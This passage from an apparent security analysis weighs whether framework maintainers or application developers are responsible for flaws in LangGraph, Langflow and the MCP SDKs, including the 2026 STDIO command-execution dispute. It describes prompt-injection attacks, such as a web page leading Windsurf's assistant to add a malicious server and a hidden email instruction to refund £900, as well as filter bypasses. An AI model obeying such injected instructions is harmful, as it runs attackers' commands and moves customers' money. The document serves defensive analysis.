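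Some of the harm could still be the application developer's fault. If an application relies on the filter to keep customers apart but lets each customer fill it in, a customer could enter someone else's name and read their history without any SQL injection. The developer should have the application's code supply the customer's identity. But that mistake alone would expose only the agent's saved states. The attacker needed LangGraph's unsafe query to run arbitrary SQL, and its unsafe loading code to run commands on the server.

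The maintainers made a more persuasive distinction elsewhere in the same advisory. LangGraph also inserted the limit on the number of results directly into its queries. The maintainers fixed this but didn't call it a vulnerability, because the function asks for a whole number and an attacker could exploit it only if the application passed unchecked text instead. Porat pointed out that Python doesn't enforce such requirements when a program runs. Still, a developer who ignores a clearly stated type has a weaker complaint than one who passes text as a field name, which is supposed to be text.

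The two sides disagreed more about the loading flaw. In GitHub's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), published on 5 March, the maintainers called it a "post-exploitation / defense-in-depth issue", meaning it matters mainly after an attacker has broken in. They wrote that an attacker would have to alter the stored data, and that they knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. But Porat had reported both flaws to them in November 2025, and the combined attack doesn't alter any stored data, because the invented row exists only in the search results.

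The maintainers' assessment is reasonable for servers that had installed the SQL fix from December 2025, which Porat agrees breaks the chain. But existing deployments also included servers without that fix, and a developer who read only the March advisory would have had little reason to hurry.

The March release also left the dangerous behaviour on by default. Unless the developer enabled a strict mode, LangGraph still rebuilt every type of object and only logged a warning about unfamiliar ones. GitHub nevertheless lists version 1.0.10 as fixed, so a scanner will not flag an application that is still exposed to anyone who can write to its stored states. By contrast, LangChain made the safe setting the default for its own serialization code in December. LangGraph's maintainers may have left strict mode off because it could break applications that save unusual objects.

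Another fix followed in June. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes a similar flaw in how LangGraph loads states saved as JSON, which could also lead to code execution if someone had tampered with them. Five days earlier, Porat had written that the JSON route did not lead to code execution. Porat knew this code well and still apparently underestimated the risk, so application developers can hardly be expected to judge it themselves.

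### Did the framework break a promise?

These cases suggest that a framework is at fault when it doesn't work as a careful developer could reasonably expect. That expectation may come from a statement in the documentation, but it can also come from a function's name or the presence of a login page. A careful developer reads the documentation and follows its warnings, but doesn't audit the framework's source code.

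Developers had reason to expect that LangChain would still treat data as data after saving and reloading it, but it didn't always do so. Because Langflow had a login, they could also expect that strangers couldn't run code, though its maintainers never promised to protect logged-in users from each other. In LangGraph, developers could expect a field name in a filter only to narrow a search. They could expect less protection when LangGraph loaded an agent's stored states, because they should know to keep outsiders away from those states. But a SQL flaw in LangGraph let an outsider supply a false state without touching the stored ones, so developers could have guarded the database properly and still been attacked.

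The test also explains some earlier cases better than asking whether a new framework version could make the application safe. LangChain could have protected every user of its Python tool by deleting it, but the tool, unlike LLMMathChain, did what its name described. The shop's query tool also ran the queries it received, so the shop can't claim that the framework's maintainers misled it.

Maintainers write most of the promises about what a framework does, and can withdraw them. Langflow's maintainers now tell users that its access controls "are designed for usability, not security enforcement". Read broadly, that sentence could excuse almost any failure of those controls. Maintainers should be able to state real limits, such as the lack of isolation between users, but a general disclaimer shouldn't cancel what the rest of the product leads people to expect. Default settings, tutorials and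 common uses are also evidence of what was promised.

People will still disagree about how careful a developer has to be. In the case of LangChain's CSV agent, the test narrows the argument to how prominent and specific the documentation's warning was, but doesn't settle it.

A framework's failure to work as promised does not clear the application developer of responsibility. A company that let strangers search its agents' histories and relied only on a filter to separate customers' data made its own mistake, which LangGraph's December fix won't correct.

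## The 2026 dispute over how MCP starts local servers

The maintainers of LangChain, Langflow and LangGraph fixed the flaws in their own code, even when they played down the danger. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a flaw in the official software development kits (SDKs) for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but the SDKs' maintainers declined to fix it. Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, replied that the behaviour was expected. Nobody seriously disputed what the code did, so the argument was almost entirely about who should have made it safe.

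### How an application starts a local server

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application. It can run on the same machine as the application or on a remote one that the application reaches over the web. The STDIO transport handles local servers and is named after standard input and output, the channels that programs on one computer commonly use to exchange text.

1. The application gives the SDK a command, which consists of a program's name and a list of arguments. For a server written in Python, the program is Python and the argument is the server's file.
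2. The SDK has the operating system start that program, usually with the same access to files and passwords as the application.
3. The application and the new program exchange opening messages, known as a handshake, to confirm that both use MCP.
4. If the handshake succeeds, the application can call the server's tools. If it fails, the SDK returns an error.

Saleme explains in *Anthropic says MCP command execution is expected behavior* that the program starts before the handshake can establish whether it is a real server. The command has therefore already run by the time an error appears. If an attacker replaces the server's command with one that deletes files, the files are deleted and the application reports a failed connection.

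OX presented it as a failure of the SDK that it starts a program before checking whether the program uses MCP. It is hard to see how this order could change, because the SDK can't learn whether a program uses MCP without starting it. An attacker could also write a program that deletes files and then completes the MCP handshake.

Who chose the command matters more. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* contrasts a safe and an unsafe use of the same SDK function. In the safe one, the developer writes the program and its arguments into the application, where users can't change them. In the unsafe one, the application copies both from user input. The SDK receives ordinary text in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two.

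### What OX reported

OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that lets users add their own STDIO servers. They found that any command entered for such a server would run on the machine hosting the tool. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they first suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, which GPT Researcher uses, then traced the behaviour to the underlying MCP SDK. The adapter passes the command to the SDK unchanged.

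They went on to look for the same pattern elsewhere. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the attacks into four families:

- The attacker enters a command in a product's settings for adding MCP servers. Some of the products required a login and others didn't.
- The product permits only certain programs, but the attacker uses the arguments of a permitted program to run something else.
- A prompt injection makes an AI coding assistant edit its own MCP configuration file, adding a "server" that is really the attacker's command.
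- The settings screen offers only remote servers, but the attacker alters the web request behind the screen to ask for a local one.

OX Security's announcement of the research, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, gives a different fourth family: malicious listings in MCP marketplaces, the directories where developers find servers to install. OX submitted a harmless test listing to 11 marketplaces, and nine published it. GitHub rejected it and Cline didn't respond, according to TechTalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*.

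The marketplace test exposed a different weakness from the one in the SDK. A developer who installs a malicious server has chosen to run an attacker's program, and checking the command that starts it won't reveal what the program contains. Either marketplaces have to review their listings or developers have to run the servers in isolation.

OX also ran commands on six live services with paying customers, which is strong evidence that companies had made this mistake in real products. Its estimates of total exposure are much weaker evidence. OX estimated that the problem affected software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. OX benefits from large numbers because it sells protection against this kind of flaw, and it advertised new detection features in the same announcement. An application that includes the SDK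 is also vulnerable only if it lets an outsider influence the command. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, a summary for security managers, changed "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances to more than 200,000 exposed servers.

### The CVEs and their status

OX announced ten CVEs, but the table in its announcement contains only nine different numbers because it lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the error, which was still on OX's page in August. Jaaz's number is CVE-2026-30616, according to both OX's own advisory and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. INCIBE lists a severity score of 7.3 (high), while OX calls the flaw critical.

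The advisory is the better guide, and it covers more products:

| Product | CVE | How the attacker supplied the command | Status according to OX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Settings without a login, or a malicious web page | No fix listed |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, with a login | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Settings without a login | No fix listed |
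| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Settings without a login | No fix listed |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Settings, with a login | Affected up to 4.10.0 |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings, with an account anyone could create | "Patched" in the announcement, all versions affected in the advisory |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | No fix listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Settings without a login | No fix listed |
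| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Arguments of a permitted program | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Arguments of a permitted program | Unclear version range |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | No fix listed |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered web request | Hosted service fixed |
| Letta | None | Altered web request, with a login | Hosted service fixed |
| Langflow | None | Settings, with a session anyone could obtain | All versions affected |

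None of these CVEs is for the MCP SDKs or LangChain. (Langchain-Chatchat is a separate project, despite its name.) Under the CVE rules, the CVEs belong to the products because developers can use STDIO securely by setting the command themselves.

LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many models, accepted the flaw as its own. LiteLLM (2026) explained that its software had passed the command straight to the SDK, so any user with permission to create MCP servers could run commands on the host. The fix included an allowlist of the only programs that LiteLLM will start. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* also describes the flaw as LiteLLM's, although the vendor and product fields are "n/a", as they were for GmailToolkit.

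INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) gives a publication date of 15 July, about three months after OX's disclosure, and a severity score of 9.8. A score that high normally means an attacker doesn't need to log in, but LiteLLM says that exploiting this vulnerability requires a login.

A related flaw in LiteLLM was more urgent, and in June CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) links to. LiteLLM let users test an MCP server before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the user supplied. According to GitLab, anyone with a valid key for the gateway could run a test, because LiteLLM didn't check the user's role. Whether or not the SDK was at fault, only LiteLLM could have checked that the user was an administrator.

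### Four products with different faults

Letta hosts AI agents that remember past conversations. Its settings screen offered only remote MCP servers, but the code behind it still accepted STDIO. OX intercepted the request that the screen sent when testing a connection, changed the server type to STDIO and ran commands on Letta's production machines. Letta was at fault because a settings screen can't limit what an attacker sends, so the server has to reject forbidden options.

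Langflow's default settings were a bigger problem than its use of STDIO. Anyone who could reach a Langflow server could get a session through its automatic login feature, then add an MCP server with any command. OX found more than 915 publicly accessible Langflow servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, but didn't establish that all of them were vulnerable. OX reported the problem on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

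A safer MCP SDK would hardly have helped, because Langflow lets logged-in users run Python anyway. IBM, which owns Langflow, confirmed this in October when it disclosed further flaws. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, describes how an attacker could use automatic login to get an administrator's session, connect to Langflow's own MCP tools and create a workflow containing Python code. This attack didn't need a malicious STDIO command. Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, turned automatic login off by default in the official packages.

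Flowise is another visual builder for AI workflows. Its maintainers had at least seen the danger, so they permitted only a few programs and stripped special characters from the input. One permitted program was npx, which runs JavaScript packages and which many MCP servers need. But npx has an option that lets it run any command, and OX used that to get past the filter in one step. Upsonic's filter had the same flaw. Flowise's maintainers deserve some credit for trying, but they checked the program's name without properly controlling what it could do.

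Windsurf is a code editor with an AI assistant that could edit the file listing the user's MCP servers. In OX's attack, a web page gave the assistant hidden instructions to add a server, and Windsurf changed the file and ran the command without asking the user to approve either step. This was Windsurf's mistake, because its makers let the assistant change the file unsupervised. OX calls the attack "zero-click", which is a slight exaggeration, since its own account begins with the victim visiting a website and copying a prompt from it.

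OX found similar behaviour in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but their vendors didn't consider it a vulnerability because the tools asked the user for at least one approval first. OX objects that users may approve a change without knowing what it contains. This objection is fair for any editor that hides the command, but weaker for Copilot, which OX says showed an explicit warning.

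### What the companies said

Most of the companies' replies are public only because OX repeated them, so it is worth separating their words from OX's summaries.

Anthropic told OX that it didn't consider the report a valid vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to the one sentence of its reply that ITPro quotes. That reasoning makes sense for a coding assistant that asks before editing its configuration, but it doesn't address a web application like Langflow, where the attacker fills in the settings and nobody is asked for approval.

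OX also paraphrases Anthropic as taking a broader position, that STDIO's behaviour is a secure default and developers are responsible for checking the input. OX says it told Anthropic that it planned to publish and that Anthropic did not object. ITPro asked Anthropic for comment but did not report a reply.

LangChain told OX that its adapter's behaviour was expected, and TechTalks reports that LangChain believes application authors must validate their own input. This fits LangChain's published bounty rules, which exclude cases where the framework runs a developer's configuration as designed. OX is the only source for the "by design" reply from FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers and clients.

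Google's position is even less clear. OX lists two Google products, Gemini CLI and Firebase Studio, among those whose makers rejected its reports. It says vendors gave three reasons: the product is meant to let users run code, the code is only a transport layer, or the command runs in a sandbox. It doesn't say which Google gave. TechTalks reports that Microsoft also called the behaviour expected, but doesn't quote the company. Makers of code editors more generally argued that users have to decide whether they trust a project before opening it.

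OX concedes that a sandbox can keep an attacker away from other customers' data, but points out that the attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or hide the origin of other attacks. This would harm the company running the service, but much less than a takeover of its servers would.

### Who ran MCP, and what changed afterwards

Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in December 2025, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The foundation was therefore formally in charge of the protocol when OX published its findings four months later, though many reports of the dispute treated MCP as Anthropic's property.

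But Anthropic still did much of the work on MCP. In February 2026, the security policy for MCP's reference servers listed Anthropic as their maintainer and offered bounties for flaws in the SDKs Anthropic maintained. OX reasonably directed its complaint to Anthropic, though Anthropic could no longer decide alone to change the protocol.

The reference servers are example programs that show how to build an MCP server. The policy describes them as educational and not ready for production, and it excludes them from the bounty. This disclaimer doesn't settle the STDIO dispute, because the code that starts the command is in the SDKs, which developers are supposed to use in real products.

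After OX's report, Anthropic updated its guidance to recommend caution with STDIO adapters, and stressed that developers were responsible for securing their code. By July, the MCP project's *Security Policy* set out the trust boundary in more detail. The application and a local server may have equivalent access to the machine, and the SDK doesn't protect either from the other. A malicious server can already run code because the application has started it. The maintainers add that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs servers with reduced access must enforce the isolation themselves.

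These limits are fair, but they mainly concern attacks between an application and a server. In most of OX's cases, a third party chose which program to start. The policy's reasoning still implies that the application is responsible, since it has to decide whether to start the program. A developer reading the summary could miss that, so a plain warning never to take the command from an untrusted user would be more useful.

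The project's handling of other flaws answers part of OX's complaint. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, the maintainers check whether the others share it so they can publish the fixes together. GitHub assigns the CVEs. Injection flaws in the SDKs remain in scope, as do problems an attacker can reach through a remote connection.

On 28 July 2026, MCP had its largest revision since launch. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reported that all four main SDKs supported it by the end of the first day. The main changes made remote servers easier to run at scale and tightened how users log in to them, but didn't restrict which local commands an SDK will start.

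If anything, the revision gave developers more security work. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises an analysis by the internet company Akamai. Servers no longer have to store information about each session, so the application may hold it instead. An attacker who tampers with that information could hijack a task or reach someone else's data. Akamai also credited the revision with removing several older risks. Kale, who builds systems on MCP, thought the shift of security work to developers mattered more than the gains in scale.

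In November, the remit of the MCP project's Security Interest Group included process isolation for STDIO, and the group worked with the SDK maintainers on common security defaults. According to Model Context Protocol, the group assesses proposals and passes them to the teams that own the code, so it can't order a change. It isn't clear whether any official SDK had adopted OX's proposals by December 2026.

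In November, Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the company Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in products built on MCP, including a way around security checks in Amazon software. Five published flaws had fixes, but many that the company had reported privately did not. This supports the worry that developers are struggling to secure MCP products, but it is poor evidence about STDIO, because a flaw in software that uses MCP may have nothing to do with how the software starts local servers.

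### Why leave the check to the application?

The best argument for MCP's maintainers is that the STDIO transport is meant to start programs. Penligent, a security company, notes that local developer tools have done this for decades. The danger begins when a product lets users, web requests, models or marketplaces edit the command.

Only the application can distinguish these cases. On a developer's own laptop, accepting any command is fine, because the developer could type the same command into a terminal. On a website with public registration, accepting any command gives strangers control of the server. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* says that STDIO assumes one trusted caller and doesn't detect when a second person starts sharing the server.

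Smimite thinks OX's headline was stronger than its findings supported, as explained in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*. Smimite works on CISO Assistant, a tool for managing security compliance, and checked its MCP server against the advisory. The server never starts other servers, so the attack didn't apply. Smimite concluded that the flaw was in applications that let untrusted sources set the command that starts a server, and that calling it "the core of MCP" was "a little generous".

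That is mostly right, but Smimite overstates the case by describing the official Python SDK as absent from OX's findings. The SDK is absent from the list of products with CVEs, but OX traced the attacks to its function for starting servers. Smimite looked at the part of the SDK used to build a server, which is different code. Smimite also had a product to defend, though the audit was specific enough for others to check.

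The expectation test used for LangChain and Langflow favours the maintainers here too. The SDK's function runs the command it receives in a field called "command". That name is clear enough that a careful developer should expect this behaviour, whereas the CSV agent's name didn't indicate that it used Python.

### Why fix it upstream?

OX's best argument is that if thousands of projects each have to filter commands, some will fail, while a single change in the SDK could reach them all. OX's researchers told ITPro that developers aren't security engineers and can't be expected to find the problem on their own. They think AI coding tools will make this worse, because inexperienced developers can now publish working products quickly and the tools rarely check whether the libraries they use are safe.

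There is some evidence for this. Other researchers had separately reported the same weakness in five products outside OX's table, including MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers. If people that close to the protocol could make the mistake, carelessness by outsiders doesn't fully explain it. But OX went looking for vulnerable products, and there is no comparable count of developers who used STDIO safely, so the share who get it wrong is unknown.

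SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* accepts that developers are responsible for what they build, but takes the number of successful attacks as proof that many can't meet that responsibility. OX similarly argues that "shifting responsibility to implementers does not transfer the risk". Both are good reasons for maintainers to help even if every flaw was the application's fault, because blaming the developer doesn't protect the people who use a vulnerable product.

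*Anthropic Built an RCE Into MCP and Called It "Expected Behavior"* goes further, calling the design itself defective and comparing it unfavourably with SSH, a standard way of logging in to remote computers. SSH also runs commands, but its designers assumed that the network was hostile and made it verify who was connecting. The comparison does little to support OX's case, because a user who passes that check can usually run anything. Langflow needed the same kind of check and should have provided it itself.

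Another objection concerns prompt injection. In *The SDK Defense That Won't Hold*, Pico starts with an analogy that supports Anthropic: databases don't decide whether a query is legitimate, so applications have to. Pico thinks the analogy fails when a model can edit the configuration. Even if a developer checks everything users enter, text on an attacker's web page bypasses that check and can lead the model to add a malicious server.

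This explains how a reasonably careful developer could make Windsurf's mistake. The fault still lies with Windsurf, not the SDK, because Windsurf chose to let the model write to the file and to start new servers without approval. Pico doesn't think an SDK change would solve the problem, and recommends monitoring agents for unusual behaviour. Pico's company is building a product for that, so this recommendation calls for the same caution as OX's figures.

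### Would OX's proposals have worked?

OX suggested several changes to the SDKs, and they differ a lot in what they would achieve.

An allowlist of programs is the weakest option. An SDK would have to permit Python and npx, because so many MCP servers depend on them, and either can run an attacker's code if the attacker controls the arguments, as Flowise had already shown. A strict list would also block servers written as stand-alone programs, because the SDK's maintainers can't know all their names.

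A manifest is better. The developer lists complete commands in a fixed file and names each one, and users can choose only from those names. Because the arguments are also fixed, the npx trick no longer works. A manifest would have protected Letta's hosted service, and Flowise could have used one to offer its users a set of approved servers.

But a manifest works only if attackers can't edit it. Windsurf already started its servers from a configuration file, and the attack worked by changing that file. Langflow's attackers could have ignored the manifest and run Python. Many products also exist partly to let people connect servers the developer doesn't know about, so somebody has to be able to add entries, and the SDK can't determine who that should be.

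OX's third idea is a flag that developers must set before the SDK will run arbitrary commands. Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that the flag should make clear that the function must not receive user input. Products could keep working, and auditors could search for the flag to find risky code. The flag might have prompted someone at Letta to ask why a hosted service still accepted STDIO.

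The SDK can't distinguish a fixed command from one that a user supplied. OX's own example sets the flag on the safe command, which the developer wrote into the code. If every developer who uses STDIO has to set the flag, most will do so without thinking, and its presence won't help identify dangerous products. LangChain's flags already had this problem. An adapter could even set the flag automatically, so the application's developer never sees it.

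SecurityWeek also lists a proposal for the protocol to run commands in a sandbox. Unlike the other proposals, this would limit the damage no matter who chose the command. But people often use local servers because they can reach local files and programs. Many servers would be useless if the sandbox blocked that access, so someone would have to set permissions to allow it. Jake Moore of the security company ESET, who criticized MCP's design, told ITPro that the refusal to patch it suggested a fix might break MCP's functionality.

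The MCP maintainers could combine the useful parts of these ideas. The SDKs' ordinary function would start only servers the developer had defined in advance, and a separate function with an alarming name would accept any command. PyYAML's UnsafeLoader is a precedent.

The comparison also shows why OX was too optimistic to claim that a change to the SDKs would have "instantly protected" millions of users. PyYAML's safer default still worked for ordinary files, but every STDIO server needs a command. If an application takes that command from its users, its developers would have to rewrite it before it worked again, or switch to the unsafe function and leave it as exposed as before.

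## What application developers are expected to do, 2025 and 2026

Checking the command that starts an MCP server is one of the jobs that maintainers leave to application developers. Microsoft and LangChain list others in their security documentation, and since late 2025 industry groups and government agencies have published their own lists. The lists agree on most of what developers should do but contain much less about what maintainers should do.

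### What Microsoft and LangChain ask for

Microsoft Agent Framework is a library for building agents. Microsoft calls the security of those agents a shared responsibility. The framework supplies the building blocks, while developers validate inputs, secure the flow of data and configure the tools. As of March 2026, Microsoft's main requests were:

- **Validate arguments.** Developers should compare the model's arguments with known good values instead of trying to filter out bad ones, set limits on numbers and text length, and keep file paths inside an allowed folder.
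- **Require approval for risky tools.** These include tools that change data, send messages, spend money or return sensitive information, especially if the action is hard to undo or affects many records.
- **Keep untrusted text out of system messages.** A system message carries the developer's standing instructions, and the model gives it the most weight. Microsoft counts the user's text, the model's replies and the results of tools as untrusted.
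- **Limit resources.** Developers should cap the length of inputs and outputs and the rate of requests.

Microsoft leaves resource limits to developers because it doesn't know what is reasonable for each application. That is fair, since a limit that suits a chatbot could break a product that summarises contracts. The framework also treats text with no stated role as coming from the user rather than as a system message, so a developer who forgets to label it gets the safer result.

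By default, the framework runs every tool without human approval, so a developer who adds a refund tool and does nothing else gets an agent that issues refunds unattended. Microsoft states this plainly, so a careful developer can't claim to have been misled, but running without approval is still a poor default for tools that move money.

Asking for approval before every tool call would not be much better, because developers would soon tire of approving weather lookups and switch the feature off, much as they set LangChain's flags to get rid of an error. Microsoft could instead make developers state whether each tool they add can change anything, and require approval only for those that can. Some developers would get this wrong, but they would at least have to think about it.

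LangChain asks developers to limit permissions to what the application needs, to expect the model to misuse any access it has, and to defend in depth by combining several protections, such as a read-only database login and a sandbox, because none is perfect. It warns that fine-tuning the model and designing the application well can make mistakes less common but can't eliminate them.

Microsoft's advice on arguments complements LangChain's advice on permissions. Narrow permissions block harmful calls that nobody foresaw, and checking the arguments can stop harmful calls that the permissions have to allow. LangChain's three practices don't include checking arguments or asking for approval, and read-only access, the precaution it favours, doesn't work for a tool meant to make changes. For outside services that accept changes, LangChain suggests using only the parts that already resist misuse.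 In a company's own systems, the application developer will usually have to build those parts.

### Advice from outside the frameworks

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is the most detailed of the outside guides, but it isn't independent of MCP. The coalition is an industry project whose members include companies that sell AI products, and it worked with MCP's maintainers on the recommendations. One of the paper's three editors and a co-chair of the coalition's steering committee work for Anthropic. The paper still criticises the protocol quite bluntly.

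The coalition lists 34 threats, of which only seven are specific to MCP and 19 are conventional ones such as command injection and stolen passwords. It thinks MCP makes some of the conventional ones more likely, because developers wrongly assume that input is safe once a model has processed it. It tells developers to give each tool a single purpose and never to rely on the model to check inputs or enforce limits. The shop's tool, which runs any SQL, would meet this standard if it ran one prepared query instead.

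A real example supports the coalition's point. Researchers showed that instructions hidden in a support ticket could make AI tools such as the code editor Cursor expose private database tables. Cursor had direct access to the database through an MCP server. This closely resembles the leak at the imaginary shop.

The coalition also disagrees with LangChain about containers. LangChain suggests sandboxing an agent by running it in a container, whereas the coalition warns against relying on containers as a strong security boundary and recommends adding stronger isolation. The coalition's advice is safer, particularly for an agent that runs code written by a model. Researchers had found a way out of Auto-GPT's container by 2023.

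*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which OWASP published in December 2025, lists ten risks for AI agents, including the misuse of legitimate tools, the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, and unexpected code execution. An agent's confident explanation can also persuade a person to approve something harmful. The reviewers included staff from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so framework vendors had some influence on this list too. OWASP sorts the risks by what goes wrong, so the list is a good checklist but a poor guide to who should prevent each problem.

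OWASP's main addition is the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from limiting permissions, because an agent might need permission to issue refunds but not the freedom to issue them unsupervised.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its separate list for LLM applications, gives more specific advice. It recommends building the approval step into the tool itself and having the system that receives a request, such as a database or payment service, decide whether to allow it, instead of trusting the model's judgement. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in the list's 2026 edition.

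The strictest advice comes from governments. In May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. Microsoft, by contrast, expects developers to build tools that make purchases and handle financial data, as long as they consider requiring approval.

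The agencies also want a person to approve any high-impact action. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. Under that rule, a prompt telling the model to "ask a manager if the refund seems large" would not count as an approval step.

### What the guidance asks of maintainers

The agencies address their advice to developers, vendors and operators (the organisations that run agents), and don't treat maintainers of free frameworks as a separate group. Some of the advice for developers and vendors would also suit maintainers, including defaults that fail safely and logging that is on from the start. Microsoft's approval default doesn't fit easily with the advice on safe defaults, although the agencies were writing mainly about complete agents.

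The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as a protocol that spread faster than its security developed, with a "flexible and underspecified" design. Developers of MCP clients and servers decide whether to require a login, how long access tokens last, how approval works and what to log. A server that a user has already approved can often gain new abilities without anyone asking the user again.

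The NSA wants clearer specifications and better tools for checking MCP software, but its detailed recommendations are for the organisations that adopt MCP and the developers who build clients and servers. Similarly, the coalition lists several things the protocol lacks, such as limits on resource use and built-in support for detailed permissions, but names MCP's maintainers only as part of a "longer term" audience.

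Both organisations were writing for people who need to protect a system now. A company can put a filter in front of an MCP server this week, but it can't rewrite the protocol. The organisations' advice is about who should act first, not who caused the problem, so it doesn't show that security is mostly the developer's responsibility. The NSA's criticism of the specification suggests that MCP's maintainers share the blame for some of the problem.

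The Model Context Protocol project's rules say that an application offering one-click setup for local servers "MUST" first show the user the entire command, warn that running it could be dangerous, and get explicit approval. Running the server in a sandbox is only a recommendation ("SHOULD"). The consent rule would help someone who clicks a malicious setup link, but it doesn't clearly cover attacks like the one on Windsurf, which didn't use one.

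Another part of the same guidance is a good argument for giving maintainers more responsibility. When an MCP client runs on a server, the project recommends blocking requests to private network addresses to prevent SSRF, but it advises developers not to write the check by hand because attackers can disguise an address in ways that homemade code often misses. If most developers would get a check wrong and every application needs the same one, the maintainer should write it. LangChain already has a similar filter in its core package.

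Maintainers are therefore best placed to provide protections that are the same for every application. Developers are responsible for protections that depend on the business, and whoever operates the live accounts and machines is responsible for protections that depend on them.

### A support agent that can issue refunds

Suppose the shop gives its support agent a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount, then sends a request to a payment company. An attacker buys a £40 jumper and emails a complaint about a hole in it, with a hidden instruction to refund £900. The model calls the tool with the correct order number and an amount of 900. The amount matches the schema because it is a number.

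The joint guidance from the six agencies includes a similar scenario. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to a support agent, exploits permissions that the agent checked only once, and eventually reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies blame poor design, fixed permissions and weak separation between agents, but they don't say who should have supplied each protection. For the shop, a sensible division would be:

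| Control | Who is best placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Argument types | Maintainer | The framework parses every tool call, so one correct check protects every application. The developer still has to write an accurate schema. |
| Amount limit | Developer | The shop's own code can look up what the customer paid. The maintainer has no access to that information. |
| Credentials | Operator | The operator controls the payment account and can issue a restricted key, then cancel it after an attack. |
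| Approval | Developer | The developer knows which refunds are unusual or hard to reverse. The maintainer should supply a pause that the model can't skip. |
| Logging | Operator | The operator can see the whole system running and can store the records where the agent can't change them. |
| Patching | Maintainer, then operator | The maintainer has to release the fix, and the operator has to get it onto the live server. |

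The amount limit stops this attack. The tool's code looks up the order, finds that the customer paid £40 and rejects the £900 refund. Putting the limit in the prompt instead would be much weaker.

The limit has to apply to the order's total refunds, or the attacker could ask for £40 five times. A legitimate request could also go through twice if the connection failed and the application tried again. The NSA points out that MCP itself doesn't stop a repeated request from taking effect again, so the developer has to. One way is to give each refund a unique reference and have the payment company ignore duplicates. The tool should also always return the money to the card used for the purchase, rather than let the model choose where it goes.

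The attacker might still get £40 by lying about the hole. A human employee could fall for the same lie, so it is ordinary fraud and not a security flaw in the agent.

The payment key's permissions limit what an attacker can do after getting past the developer's code, for example by taking over the agent's server. The operator can use a key that allows refunds but not other transfers, and ask the payment company to enforce a daily maximum. OWASP recommends this kind of outside check.

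The shop might pay refunds below £50 automatically and send only larger ones to an employee for approval, because the coalition warns that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. The employee should also see the price and any earlier refunds from the shop's own records, because a model that has followed an attacker's instructions could write a convincing but false summary.

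The advice on logging conflicts slightly. The coalition wants a record of each tool call, its arguments and the prompt that led to it. Microsoft warns developers not to log full conversations in production, because they can contain personal information. The shop could log the order number, amount, approver and support ticket, and leave the customer's email in the ticket system. Investigators could still find the email there, and it wouldn't be copied into a log that more people can read.

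Operators can only patch what they know is installed, so the NSA recommends keeping an inventory of MCP agents and tools with their versions. But updating the framework can't add the £40 limit that the shop forgot to set. If the framework issued a refund while an employee was still deciding whether to approve it, that would be the maintainer's fault, even if the shop had also forgotten to set a limit.

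In a small company, the developer and operator may be the same person. The division of work matters more when a contractor builds the agent and the shop runs it, since each could assume the other had restricted the payment key. The agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, so here the contractor and the shop would agree who does each job before the agent goes live.

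Under a strict reading of the agencies' advice, the shop shouldn't build this agent because it moves money. The shop could reasonably argue that small refunds are a low-risk task if the tool has a firm limit, a restricted key and approval for larger amounts, but not if it pays any amount the model generates.

### When the maintainer also runs the service

The division of responsibility is clearer for LangSmith, LangChain's hosted service for monitoring and deploying agents. LangChain is responsible for the platform, including its servers, backups and encryption. It says it fixes confirmed critical flaws in less than two weeks and high-severity ones within 30 days.

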